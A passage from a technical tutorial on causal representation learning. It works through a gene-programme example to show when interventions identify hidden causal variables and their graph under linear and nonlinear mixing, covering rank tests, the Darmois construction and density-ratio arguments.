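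But adding H may conflict with the assumption that f is invertible. If H influences V1 and V2 but affects genes only through them, the gene counts depend only on V1 and V2, and H cannot be recovered from them. With n = 3, f is therefore not invertible. With n = 2, f is invertible, but the noise terms of V1 and V2 are dependent, which the causal model forbids. An estimate of the dimension of the surface would be 2 and would not reveal the problem. The setup therefore covers only common causes that affect the observations directly, such as a difference in laboratory conditions that shifts many genes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that including all common causes can make a system very large and strain the assumption that f is invertible.

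Even when a hidden common cause leaves a trace in the data, the researcher has to recover it along with the variables she cares about. Moran and Aragam list how to handle such unwanted factors among the field's open questions. Jiang and Aragam can infer the number of hidden variables because they assume an intervention on each one. That assumption would fail for a common cause the researcher overlooked. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (Ren, Wang and Huang, 2026) requires neither a known number of hidden variables nor an invertible f when the hidden variables are streams of events in time, such as neurons firing or mutations accumulating. But it assumes a specific form for how past events raise the rate of future ones.

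## Why can one intervention fail even when the mixing is linear?

With a linear mixing function, the simplest kind, each observation is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, with weights the researcher does not know. Even when the researcher knows the mixing is linear, an intervention on one of two hidden variables can fail to show whether there is an arrow between them. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two hidden variables and two observations.

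### Two models that fit the same experiment

Suppose gene programme 1 suppresses gene programme 2, and the biologist measures two genes. All quantities are deviations from an average, so they can be negative.

V1 = U1, V2 = −V1 + U2

X1 = 2V1 − 2V2, X2 = −V1 + 2V2

The noise terms U1 and U2 are independent and each have variance 1, so V2 has variance 2 and covariance −1 with V1. In the biologist's data, X1 has variance 20, X2 has variance 13, and their covariance is −16.

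She then runs an experiment that cuts the variance of V1 to 1/4. V1 has no causes, so it makes no difference whether the intervention is soft or perfect. The variances of X1 and X2 fall to 8 and 25/4, and their covariance becomes −7.

Now replace V2 by −V1 + U2 in the formulas for the two genes:

X1 = 4V1 − 2U2, X2 = −3V1 + 2U2

This is the independent solution, with learned variables V1 and U2 and no arrow. In the original data, it gives variances 16 + 4 = 20 and 9 + 4 = 13 and covariance −12 − 4 = −16. After the experiment, the variances are 4 + 4 = 8 and 9/4 + 4 = 25/4, and the covariance is −3 − 4 = −7. Both models assign the same X1 and X2 to every cell, so they agree on more than variances and covariances.

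### Why the response of V2 is invisible

If the biologist had measured V1 and V2 directly, she would have seen the variance of V2 fall from 2 to 5/4 when she intervened on V1, and concluded that V1 causes V2. But she sees only the two genes, and both would respond to the experiment in either model.

V1 affects each gene both directly and through V2. It raises X1 by 2 units directly and by another 2 through V2, because V1 lowers V2 and V2 lowers X1. It lowers X2 by 1 unit directly and by another 2 through V2. The experiment gives information only about the totals, 4 and −3. In the independent solution, the mixing function accounts for both totals in full, so no arrow between the hidden variables is needed.

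The true encoder computes the second variable as V2 = X1/2 + X2, while the independent solution uses U2 = 3X1/2 + 2X2. The experiment changes the variance of one combination and not the other, but the biologist doesn't know which combination is a gene programme. For any number c, V2 + cV1 fits both datasets, with an arrow of strength c − 1 from V1. Setting c = 0 gives the true variable, and c = 1 gives the independent solution. Even if she knew from other work that there is an arrow, she could not recover V2, because every c except 1 gives an arrow.

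The substitution depends on V2 being a linear function of V1. If V2 were a nonlinear function of V1, X1 and X2 would be nonlinear functions of V1 and U2, and a researcher who assumed linear mixing could reject the independent solution. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of nonlinearity to recover graphs from soft interventions, which a later section covers.

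### An experiment on the effect

Suppose the biologist next performs a perfect intervention on V2, which cuts it off from V1 and gives it variance 1. V1 and V2 are now independent, each with variance 1. X1 has variance 4 + 4 = 8, X2 has variance 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is −2 − 4 = −6.

She can now apply the encoder of the independent solution to the new data. It still computes 3X1/2 + 2X2, which always equals V1 + V2. Before this experiment, V1 + V2 equaled the noise term U2, but now it is the sum of two independent variables. It has variance 2 and covariance 1 with V1.

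In a model without arrows, an intervention on one variable can change that variable's distribution, but it can't make the two variables dependent. The independent solution therefore fails. V2 + cV1 also fails for every c other than 0, because a perfect intervention on the second variable should leave it uncorrelated with V1, but the covariance of V2 + cV1 with V1 is c.

### The rank test

Squires and colleagues found a way to extract this information without trying out candidate encoders. Their test uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of X. When variables are linearly related, this inverse contains the coefficients of the sum of squared noise terms, each divided by its variance. In the original data of the example, that sum is

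U1² + U2² = (X1 + X2)² + (3X1/2 + 2X2)² = 3.25X1² + 8X1X2 + 5X2²

From purely observational data, the biologist can compute the right-hand expression, but she can't tell which two squares it came from, because it can be split into two squares in infinitely many ways.

An intervention on a single variable changes only the square that belongs to its target.

- The experiment on V1 turns V1² into 4V1², because the variance is now 1/4. The sum changes by 3V1² = 3(X1 + X2)².
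- The experiment on V2 replaces (V1 + V2)² by V2². The sum changes by V2² − (V1 + V2)² = −2X1² − 5X1X2 − 3X2².

The rank of such a change is the smallest number of squares that must be added or subtracted to write it. The experiment on V1 produces a change of rank 1, and the experiment on V2 produces a change of rank 2.

The same holds for any number of hidden variables. If the target has no causes, it is proportional to its own noise term before and after the intervention, so the change involves one combination of the observations. If the target has causes, its noise term is a combination of the target and those causes before a perfect intervention and a multiple of the target alone afterward, so the change involves two different combinations. Under linear mixing, each combination can be written in terms of X and their number stays the same, so the biologist can find the rank from the genes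 without knowing f.

A soft intervention on a variable with causes also produces a change of rank 2, unless it only rescales the variable's noise. If the biologist only reduced the variance of U2, the change would have rank 1, and the independent solution would fit all her data.

In the idealised case without measurement noise, the covariance matrix of X has no ordinary inverse if there are more genes than programmes. Squires and colleagues use a generalised inverse instead. Its rank equals the number of hidden variables, so the biologist can also use it to count the programmes.

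In her experiment on V1, the change was a multiple of (X1 + X2)², so she could conclude that the target has no causes and that it is X1 + X2, up to scale. Both conclusions are correct, since V1 = X1 + X2. But she needed to know whether the target has effects, and the rank of the change depends only on whether it has causes.

### Intervening on the effect alone

If the biologist had started with V2, she could have concluded from a change of rank 2 that the target has a cause. With only two hidden variables, the cause must be the other one, so she would have learned the graph V1 → V2 from a single experiment. Squires and colleagues point this out and add that, according to preliminary computations, the data would probably still not determine the variables.

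In this example we can find the competing solution by hand. Nobody has intervened on the cause, so its variance must be the same in both datasets. Apart from rescaling, only two combinations of V1 and V2 satisfy this, namely V1 itself and V1 + 2V2. The latter leads to the representation

Z1 = (V1 + 2V2)/√5, Z2 = (2V1 − V2)/√5

In the original data, Z1 and Z2 have variances 1 and 2 and covariance −1, the same as V1 and V2. After the perfect intervention on V2, both pairs have variances 1 and 1 and covariance 0. If the noise is normal, this "mirror solution" fits both datasets as well as the true variables do. It has the correct graph and arrow strength, but each of its variables mixes the two gene programmes.

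The table gives the variance of the first variable, the variance of the second and their covariance, for each candidate in each dataset.

| Candidate variables | Original data | Experiment on V1 | Experiment on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 (the truth) | 1, 2, −1 | 0.25, 1.25, −0.25 | 1, 1, 0 |
| V1 and V1 + V2 (independent solution) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Z1 and Z2 (mirror solution) | 1, 2, −1 | 0.85, 0.65, −0.55 | 1, 1, 0 |

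The experiment on V2 rules out the independent solution, and the experiment on V1 rules out the mirror solution. In the V1 experiment, the variance of Z1 falls from 1 to 0.85 and the slope of Z2 on Z1 changes from −1 to about −0.65. Both mechanisms would have to change at once, which can't result from an intervention on a single variable. This is still true if the arrow between Z1 and Z2 is reversed. Together, the two experiments leave only the true solution, up to relabelling and rescaling.

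### Does non-normal noise help?

When variables are measured and linearly related, non-normal noise reveals the causal direction without any experiment, but it reveals less when the variables are hidden. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, study the hidden case with cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. The later cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, but for other distributions they contain enough information to recover the weights with which each noise term enters the observations, up to order and scale.

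The biologist in the example would find that U1 enters the two genes with weights (4, −3) and U2 with weights (−2, 2), the same weights as in the independent solution. Leyes Carreno and colleagues note that a solution with an empty graph always fits a single environment, because one set of weights is not enough to tell which part comes from the mixing and which from the arrows.

The biologist can learn more by comparing environments. After the experiment on V1, each set of weights keeps its proportions, so she learns nothing about an arrow between V1 and V2. After the experiment on V2, the weights of U1 change from (4, −3) to (2, −1), because the experiment removes the route through V2. The difference, (2, −2), is proportional to the weights of V2, so she can infer that V1 had been acting on the genes through V2.

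The weights after this experiment are those of V1 and V2 themselves. So with two hidden variables and non-normal noise, a perfect intervention on the effect alone determines both the graph and the variables. The mirror solution would match the covariances but not the higher cumulants.

Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that non-normal noise does not lower the worst-case number of interventions needed. However, with non-normal noise, the data can determine the graph and the mixing weights even when there are more hidden variables than observed ones, for example three programmes and two genes. Normal noise would not be enough for this. Even with non-normal noise, no linear encoder could recover the activity of each programme in each cell.

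### How many interventions do d hidden variables need?

Squires and colleagues prove a general version of the example. Suppose a linear causal model has d hidden variables and the mixing function is linear and invertible. Observational data and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable determine the graph and the variables, up to relabelling and rescaling. The researcher doesn't need to know the targets, and the noise can have any distribution, because the proof uses only covariances. Soft interventions determine only which variables are ancestors of which. Squires and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one that, in this linear setting, required 2d interventions and a graph with no more arrows than variables.

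They also prove that d is the smallest number of interventions that works in the worst case. For measured variables the corresponding number is d − 1, as Eberhardt and colleagues established. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, point out that nonlinear mixing also requires at least d interventions in the worst case, because it includes linear mixing as a special case.

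To see why d − 1 interventions can fail, take the chain V1 → V2 → V3 and suppose the biologist has intervened on V1 and V2 but not on V3. Let V3 = V2 + U3, and let f1, f2 and f3 be the lists of weights with which the three variables enter the genes. Then

X = f1V1 + f2V2 + f3V3 = f1V1 + (f2 + f3)V2 + f3U3

A model with the variables V1, V2 and U3, and with no arrow into U3, gives the same data in every environment. In this model, programme 2 acts on more genes instead of driving programme 3.

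The same substitution works for a variable in the middle of the chain. If the biologist left out V2, she can replace it by U2 and let V3 depend on V1 and U2. The chain V1 → V2 → V3 becomes the collider V1 → V3 ← U2. A conditional independence test would distinguish a chain from a collider without an experiment if the variables were measured, but here they are hidden. One graph contains V2 and the other U2, and each implies the correct independences among its own variables.

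This argument applies to any graph. If a variable has a cause and nobody has intervened on it, a spurious representation can replace it with its noise term. So the difference between d and d − 1 understates how much harder the problem becomes when the variables are hidden. A few well-chosen interventions are usually enough for measured variables, but in this linear setting, every hidden variable that has a cause needs its own intervention if each intervention has a single target.

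Interventions can sometimes be skipped, but only on variables without causes. For example, the experiment on V2 alone revealed the graph. Moran and Aragam summarise the theorem as requiring an intervention on every hidden variable to recover the graph. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem concerns the worst case.

Interventions with several targets can reduce this number, as they do for measured variables. *Beyond identifiability* gives a method for linear mixing in which each experiment holds several hidden variables constant. If an experiment in the example held V2 at zero, the genes would satisfy X1 = 2V1 and X2 = −V1. All cells would lie on a line whose direction gives the weights of V1. With more variables, each experiment gives the space spanned by the weights of the variables it did not hold constant, and the biologist intersects these spaces to find the weights of a single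 variable.

The choice of targets follows the stricter form of Hyttinen and colleagues' rule for measured variables. For any two variables, some experiment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Four experiments are enough for six variables, and six for twenty. The rank test does not help here, because an experiment with several targets can target both variables that have causes and variables that have none.

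The method requires interventions that remove all variation from their targets, which a gene knockdown would not do. It also requires two datasets without such interventions, and the noise variances must differ between them by a factor that is different for each hidden variable. The researcher uses these two datasets to find the graph once she has the variables.

### Recovering the variables step by step

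The proof that d interventions are sufficient also gives an algorithm, which starts with the variables that have no causes and works outwards. Several datasets may come from interventions on the same variable. The biologist can detect this because the inverse covariances of two such datasets generally differ by a matrix of rank 1, and she keeps one dataset per target.

1. For each experiment, she computes the change in the inverse covariance relative to the observational data. An experiment whose change has rank 1 targeted a variable without causes, and the change gives the combination of genes that equals this variable, up to scale. In the example, this is X1 + X2.
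2. She removes the directions she has already found from the remaining changes. If only one direction is left in the change from some experiment, all the causes of its target are among the variables already found. In the example, removing X1 + X2 from the change produced by the experiment on V2 leaves the direction X1 − X2.
3. To find out which of the earlier variables are ancestors of the new target, she repeats the removal but leaves out one of them at a time. If more than one direction then remains, the variable she left out is an ancestor. Here, leaving out X1 + X2 means removing nothing, and the change has rank 2, so V1 is an ancestor of V2.
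4. The direction from step 2 can still contain a contribution from the ancestors. She eliminates it using the fact that a perfect intervention makes the target uncorrelated with its ancestors. In the experiment on V2, the covariance of X1 − X2 with X1 + X2 is 8 − 5 = 3, and X1 + X2 has variance 1. She therefore subtracts 3(X1 + X2) from X1 − X2, which gives −2X1 − 4X2 = −4V2.
5. Having recovered every variable up to scale, she returns to the observational data and regresses each variable on its ancestors. The nonzero coefficients are the arrows. The coefficient of −4V2 on V1 is 4, so there is an arrow from V1 to V2.

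With soft interventions, she could carry out steps 1 to 3 but not step 4, because a soft intervention leaves the target correlated with its causes.

The algorithm relies on exact ranks, which never occur in finite samples. Squires and colleagues therefore treat a change as having rank 1 if its largest singular value accounts for nearly all of the sum of squared singular values. In their simulations, they set the threshold at 99 per cent.

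This threshold would fail in the example. The rank 2 change from the experiment on V2 has singular values of about 5.05 and 0.05, so the larger one accounts for 99.99 per cent of the sum of squares. In step 3 the method would treat the change as having rank 1 and miss the arrow, however many cells the biologist measured. With a higher threshold it would detect the arrow, but only if she measured enough cells to estimate the inverse covariances very precisely.

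The difficulty comes from the mixing. If the biologist could measure V1 and V2 directly, the same change would have singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62, and the larger one would account for only 87 per cent of the sum of their squares. The change is made up of the squares of two combinations, V2 and V1 + V2, which are quite different as functions of the programmes. As functions of the genes, they are X1/2 + X2 and 3X1/2 + 2X2, which point in nearly the same direction.

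## Why does nonlinear mixing make the ambiguity worse?

With linear mixing, an experiment on V2 ruled out the independent solution because the biologist had only linear encoders to choose from. But gene counts may not be weighted sums. A gene's activity can level off as a programme becomes more active, or rise only when two programmes are active together. If f can be any smooth invertible function, so can the encoder. An experiment on V1 left the candidates V2 + cV1 for the second variable under linear mixing, with one unknown number c, but it leaves a far larger set of functions of V1 and V2 under nonlinear mixing.

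### Independent variables that are not the true ones

In independent component analysis (ICA), the hidden variables are independent, so there is no graph to find. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie et al., 2025) describes nonlinear ICA as causal representation learning with an empty graph, so any ambiguity in ICA carries over to the harder problem, where the graph must also be learned. When the mixing is linear and at most one hidden variable is normally distributed, a single dataset determines all the hidden variables up to order and scale.

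Suppose that two unrelated programmes have activities V1 and V2, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, and that the biologist measures

X1 = V1 + V2, X2 = V1

Linear ICA would recover V1 and V2. But the total V1 + V2 and the share V1/(V1 + V2) are also independent, because among cells with a total of s, V1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and s, so the share is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever s is. An encoder that computes X1 and X2/X1 is smooth and invertible, and its outputs are independent. If nonlinear encoders are allowed, the biologist has no reason to prefer the two activities to the total and the share.

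The same trick works for any two observed variables with a positive density. Let F(x1) be the fraction of cells whose X1 is at most x1, and let F(x2 | x1) be the fraction whose X2 is at most x2 among cells with X1 = x1. Set

Z1 = F(x1), Z2 = F(x2 | x1)

Applying a continuous variable's own distribution function to it makes it uniform between 0 and 1. Z1 is therefore uniform, and so is Z2 among the cells that share a value of X1. Since Z2 has the same distribution for every value of X1, it is independent of Z1. The step is invertible because Z1 determines X1, and X1 and Z2 together determine X2. This is the Darmois construction, which the statistician Georges Darmois published in 1951. In the exponential example, F(x2 | x1) is x2/x1, the share.

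The construction doesn't depend on how the data were generated. Z1 depends only on X1, so gene 1 looks like an independent hidden variable, although it responds to both programmes. If the biologist starts with X2 instead, gene 2 looks like one. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), call this absurd, since any observed variable could be taken for a component on the basis of independence alone. They add that non-normality, which makes linear ICA possible, doesn't help here. An invertible function of one variable can turn any continuous distribution into a normal one, and a nonlinear f can absorb that function.

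Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and in the 1999 journal version, that an unrestricted mixing function always allows infinitely many solutions. They constructed families of these solutions, which can mix the true variables in almost any way.

The biologist can also run the construction backwards. From two independent uniform variables, Z1 and Z2, she can produce a pair with any joint density by using Z1 to pick the first value and Z2 to pick the second given the first. If she runs the original construction and then the reversed one, she gets an invertible encoder that turns the gene counts into, say, two normal variables with correlation 0.9. Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Component Analysis*, chain two Darmois constructions in this way to show that a standard type of neural network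 can turn causally related variables into independent noise.

When variables are measured, we can tell from observational data whether two of them are dependent, and with three or more we can orient some arrows. We can do neither from one dataset when the variables are hidden and the mixing is unrestricted, because every graph fits the data, with arrows of any strength.

### Mixing two variables without changing their distribution

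There is another way to see the ambiguity, which starts from the hidden variables. Let V1 and V2 be independent standard normal variables, and picture each cell as a point in the plane. The cloud of points is circular, so the direction of a point from the centre is uniform and independent of its distance ρ from the centre. Now rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance, for instance ρ² radians:

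Z1 = V1 cos(ρ²) − V2 sin(ρ²), Z2 = V1 sin(ρ²) + V2 cos(ρ²), ρ² = V1² + V2²

The directions at every distance are uniform both before and after the rotation, so Z1 and Z2 are independent standard normal variables, just like V1 and V2. But they cannot stand in for the two programmes. When V1 rises from 1 to 2 and V2 stays at zero, (Z1, Z2) moves from about (0.54, 0.84) to about (−1.31, −1.51), so both learned variables change sign.

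Rotating every point by the same angle also preserves the distribution, which is why linear ICA fails for normal variables. With nonlinear mixing, the angle can be any smooth function of ρ², so the biologist is left with an unknown function instead of an unknown number.

The same problem arises with any independent continuous variables, because one can convert them to normal variables, rotate them and convert them back. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues use this idea in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) to prove that, for two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many maps leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every learned variable depend on every true one.

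Their target was research on disentanglement, which aimed to train neural networks on unlabelled images so that each learned coordinate would capture one factor, such as an object's position or colour. Many of its methods rewarded the network for making its coordinates independent. The theorem shows that a network can fully meet this objective while every coordinate mixes all the factors. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. The theorem does not rule out success on particular images, but that success would come from the network's architecture happening to favour the right solution, not from the independence of the coordinates.

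Later work still starts from the lack of identifiability. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2023), a review by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, gives it as the reason that extending linear ICA to the nonlinear case was problematic. The review describes remedies that use the order of the data in time or an additional observed variable, such as a class label. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), which studies how much data such remedies need, also starts from the fact that infinitely many solutions exist without added structure. The additional variable can be an environment label, so the remedies resemble the use of several datasets in causal representation learning.

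An experiment usually breaks the symmetry that allows the rotation. If the biologist cuts the variance of V1 to 1/4, the circular cloud becomes an ellipse, and rotating its points changes its shape. Liang and colleagues construct a case in which the symmetry remains even with an intervention on each variable.

Liang and colleagues take two independent variables whose densities are flat over a middle range and fall off on either side. Each intervention changes how the density falls off but leaves part of the middle range flat, so all three datasets have constant density inside some square. One can rotate the points of a disc in that square about its centre, by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre and shrinks to zero at the edge. The rotation leaves all three distributions unchanged, so the biologist can't detect it, but inside the disc the learned variables mix the true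 ones. To exclude such cases, they require that an intervention change the slope of the target's log density almost everywhere. An intervention that changes only the tails of a variable's distribution leaves the values in the middle open to this kind of mixing.

### The independent solution under nonlinear mixing

So far, the true variables have been independent. Suppose now that V1 causes V2:

V1 = U1, V2 = tanh(V1) + U2

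The noise terms are independent standard normal variables, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write f_RF for the function that turns the noise terms into the causal variables, where RF stands for "reduced form". Here

f_RF(u1, u2) = (u1, tanh(u1) + u2)

Since V = f_RF(U), the observations are

X = f(V) = f(f_RF(U))

The independent solution takes U1 and U2 as the hidden variables and the composition of f and f_RF as the mixing function. This composition is smooth and invertible, so it is as admissible as f. The corresponding encoder recovers V1 and V2, then subtracts tanh(V1) from V2. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution".

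Unless the biologist knows that the mixing is linear, a causal arrow between hidden variables and a nonlinearity in the mixing function explain the same data equally well.

The independent solution is only one of the candidates that fit observational data. As von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, the biologist can't even learn the combined function, because nonlinear ICA is unidentifiable. She could get another independent pair by rotating U1 and U2 by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre, or yet another by using the Darmois construction. Liang and colleagues note that a given number of variables allows only finitely many graphs, while the set of spurious representations is typically infinite.

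### One experiment on the cause

Suppose the biologist intervenes on V1. The independent solution (V1, U2) still fits both datasets, as it did under linear mixing, but now many more candidates also fit, because she can replace V2 by V2 + g(V1) for any smooth function g. The average of the new variable given V1 is then tanh(V1) + g(V1), which can be any smooth curve. One choice of g gives the independent solution, another gives an effect of the opposite sign, and a third gives a wave. She can't tell from this experiment which curve describes the effect of programme 1 on programme 2.

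Liang and colleagues prove that data from perfect interventions on all but one hidden variable don't determine the variables if the remaining one has a cause, even when the researcher knows the graph and the target of each intervention. In a simple version of their counterexample, V2 follows N(V1, 1), and the candidate V2 + cV1 with c = −2 reverses the sign of V1's effect.

### One experiment on the effect

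After a perfect intervention on V2, a nonlinear encoder can sometimes keep its two variables independent in both datasets, which no linear encoder could do. An elementary derivation from the ratio of two densities shows this.

Let r(x) be the density of a cell x in the experimental data divided by its density in the original data. The biologist can estimate r without knowing anything about f. For example, she could pool equal numbers of cells from both datasets and train a classifier to predict which dataset each cell came from. If the classifier is accurate, it assigns cell x a probability of r(x)/(1 + r(x)) of coming from the experimental data.

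In terms of the hidden variables, the mixing function stretches both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The mechanism of V1 is the same in both datasets, so it cancels too. This leaves

r = p̃2(v2) / p2(v2 | v1)

where p2 is the original mechanism of V2 and p̃2 is the distribution from which the experimenter draws it. Because V1 causes V2, r depends on both variables.

Each kind of cell with r = 2 is exactly twice as common in the experimental data as in the original data, so the mix of these cells is the same in both datasets. Cells that share any other value of r also have the same mix in both datasets. Statisticians call r a sufficient statistic for the difference between the datasets, meaning that once r is known, nothing else about a cell helps to determine which dataset it came from.

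Now let

Z1 = r, Z2 = F(v1 | r)

Z2 is the fraction of cells with the same r whose V1 is at most v1. It is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of r, so it is independent of Z1. The mix of cells at each value of r is the same in both datasets, so the same holds in the experimental data, where only the distribution of Z1 changes. A model with no arrow between Z1 and Z2 and an intervention on Z1 therefore fits both datasets exactly.

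This is the Darmois construction again, with r in the place of the first observed variable. It needs some regularity, because the encoder has to be invertible. Besides smooth and positive densities, it is enough that

- r strictly increases with V2 for every value of V1, or strictly decreases for every value, and
- r covers the same range of values for every V1.

Then Z1 and Z2 together determine V1, and V1 and r determine V2. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume strict monotonicity for every intervention in their theorem on two hidden variables, because it ensures that the new mechanism differs from the old one everywhere.

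The biologist can find this solution without knowing V1. If the activity of some gene always rises with V1 among cells with the same r, she can use that gene in the definition of Z2 and get the same result. She would notice nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues prove that if the graph over two hidden variables is empty, a single intervention that meets their slope condition determines both variables up to rescaling. If she wrongly assumes an empty graph, she will therefore arrive at Z1 and Z2 every time she repeats the analysis, so that agreement is no evidence that the variables are real.

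### A worked example

Take the tanh model again, so that V1 follows N(0,1) and V2 given V1 follows N(tanh V1, 1), and suppose the experiment draws V2 from N(3,1). Write D = 3 − tanh(V1), which always lies between 2 and 4. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities is

log r = (V2 − tanh V1)²/2 − (V2 − 3)²/2 = D × (V2 − (3 + tanh V1)/2)

Since D is positive, log r strictly increases with V2, and it takes every real value whatever V1 is. Both conditions hold.

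In the original data, V2 has mean tanh V1 and variance 1 given V1. Substituting this into the formula gives log r a mean of −D²/2 and a variance of D². In the experimental data, V2 has mean 3, so log r has a mean of D²/2 and the same variance. Therefore, given V1,

log r ~ N(−D²/2, D²) before the experiment, log r ~ N(D²/2, D²) after it

Both distributions depend on V1 through D. But if we divide the second density by the first at some value l of log r, the result is

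exp[ ((l + D²/2)² − (l − D²/2)²) / (2D²) ] = exp(l)

and D has disappeared. The experiment makes cells with log r = l more common by the factor exp(l), whatever their V1. Among cells with the same log r, V1 therefore has the same distribution before and after.

Two cells with the same level of programme 1 can differ in both learned variables. A cell with V1 = 0 and V2 = 1.5 has log r = 0. About 23 per cent of cells with that log r have a V1 below zero, so its Z2 is 0.23. A cell with V1 = 0 and V2 = 3 has log r = 4.5 and a Z2 of about 0.44.

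W is Z2 converted from a uniform to a standard normal variable, which makes the candidates easier to compare. The table describes three models that fit both datasets.

| Hidden variables | Arrow | Target of the experiment | Original data | Experimental data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 (the truth) | V1 → V2 | V2, the effect | V1 ~ N(0,1), V2 ~ N(tanh V1, 1) | V1 ~ N(0,1), V2 ~ N(3,1) |
| log r and W | None | log r | Mean of log r is −4.7, W ~ N(0,1) | Mean of log r is 4.7, W ~ N(0,1) |
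| log r and W + log r | log r → W + log r | log r, the cause | Mean of log r is −4.7, second variable ~ N(log r, 1) | Mean of log r is 4.7, second variable ~ N(log r, 1) |

The last model adds log r to W, just as one can add any function of V1 to V2 after an experiment on V1. The target of the experiment is an effect in the first model, an unconnected variable in the second and a cause in the third. If the biologist had measured V1 and V2, she would have seen their covariance fall from 0.61 to zero while V1 stayed the same, and known that V1 causes V2. With hidden variables and unrestricted mixing, the same experiment can't rule out any of the possible graphs.

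Intervening on both variables at once doesn't necessarily reveal whether there is an arrow between them. *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data* (2024) uses density ratios to test whether two perturbations, such as two gene edits, act on separate hidden variables. If the hidden variables are independent, the ratio for each single perturbation involves only the variable it targets, and the ratio for the double perturbation is the product of the two single ones. But this product rule also holds when V1 causes V2 and both interventions are perfect. The single ratios are then p̃1(v1)/p1(v1) and p̃2(v2)/p2(v2 | v1), and their product is the ratio for intervening on both variables. So even when the test shows that two perturbations act separately, it doesn't rule out an arrow between their targets.

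### What linear mixing reveals and nonlinear mixing hides

The density ratio also explains why the rank test detects an arrow that a nonlinear encoder can hide. In a model without arrows, r depends only on the variable that the experiment targets. That variable must be constant along any contour of cells with the same r.

Under linear mixing and with normal noise, log r is a quadratic function of the gene counts. Its contours are straight parallel lines for a change of rank 1 and curved for a change of rank 2. Linear mixing keeps straight lines straight, so curved contours in the gene counts imply curved contours in the hidden variables. The biologist can then conclude that the target has a cause.

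In the tanh example, the contours are curved too, and the cells with log r = l lie on the curve V2 = l/D + (3 + tanh V1)/2. If the biologist knew that the mixing was linear, she could rule out every model without an arrow. But if the mixing can be nonlinear, f could have bent the contours, so their curvature is no evidence of an arrow.

Some features of the contours survive any smooth invertible function. In the linear example of the previous section, V2 = −V1 + U2 and the experiment drew V2 from N(0,1), which gives

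log r = V1²/2 + V1V2

This is zero on the lines V1 = 0 and V2 = −V1/2. The lines cross at the origin, and no smooth invertible encoder can turn them into lines that never meet, so the experiment reveals the arrow even under nonlinear mixing. The construction of Z1 and Z2 fails because r increases with V2 when V1 is positive and decreases when V1 is negative. The contours cross in this way in every linear model with normal noise in which V1 affects V2, if the experiment draws V2 from a normal distribution.

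Whether an experiment on the effect reveals the arrow can therefore depend on the values the experimenter chooses. If the biologist in the tanh example had drawn V2 from N(0,1) instead of N(3,1), D would be −tanh(V1), which changes sign at V1 = 0, and the contours would cross there. D also changes sign somewhere for any other new mean between −1 and 1, the range over which V1 can move the average of V2. With a new mean outside this range, D never changes sign and the arrow stays hidden. Even when the contours do cross, the crossing may be hard to find, because the biologist would have to estimate r precisely in that region.

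Von Kügelgen and colleagues met the same kind of solution when they proved their theorem. They had to consider candidates in which the experiment on V2 appears as an experiment on Z1, which requires that

q̃1(z1) / q1(z1) = p̃2(v2) / p2(v2 | v1)

where q1 and q̃1 are the densities of Z1 before and after the experiment. The equation doesn't force Z1 to depend on only one of the true variables, and in the tanh example log r satisfies it while mixing both. An experiment on V1 adds a second equation of this kind. In the tanh example, an experiment that raised V1 would raise the averages of both log r and W, which an intervention on a single variable can't do in a model without arrows.

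## Which interventions rule out the spurious representations?

If the biologist experiments only on V1, she can still add any function of V1 to V2, and if she experiments only on V2, she can still mistake log r for a gene programme. If she runs both experiments, few candidates are left. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the original data and one perfect intervention on each of two hidden variables generally determine the variables and the graph, up to relabelling and rescaling, even when the mixing function and the mechanisms are unrestricted. She has to know which dataset is the original, but not which experiment targeted which programme.

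The theorem assumes an invertible mixing function and faithfulness, and adds three conditions.

- All densities are smooth and positive everywhere.
- As in the previous section, each experiment's density ratio strictly increases with the target, or strictly decreases, whatever the values of the target's causes.
- The experiments satisfy a genericity condition, meaning that the original and intervened mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. Its exact form comes out of the proof.

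### If the learned model has the targets right

Suppose V1 causes V2. For one cell, let v1 and v2 be the true values and z1 and z2 the learned ones. Let J be the local stretching factor between the two descriptions, and write p for the true mechanisms, q for the learned ones and a tilde for a mechanism after an intervention. A candidate that fits all three datasets satisfies

original data: q1(z1) q2(z2 | z1) = p1(v1) p2(v2 | v1) × J

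experiment on V1: q̃1(z1) q2(z2 | z1) = p̃1(v1) p2(v2 | v1) × J

experiment on V2: q1(z1) q̃2(z2) = p1(v1) p̃2(v2) × J

J is the same each time because the biologist applies one encoder to every dataset. If the candidate has no arrow, q2(z2) replaces q2(z2 | z1) and the argument doesn't change.

1. Divide the second equation by the first. J and the mechanism of V2 cancel, which leaves q̃1(z1)/q1(z1) = p̃1(v1)/p1(v1).
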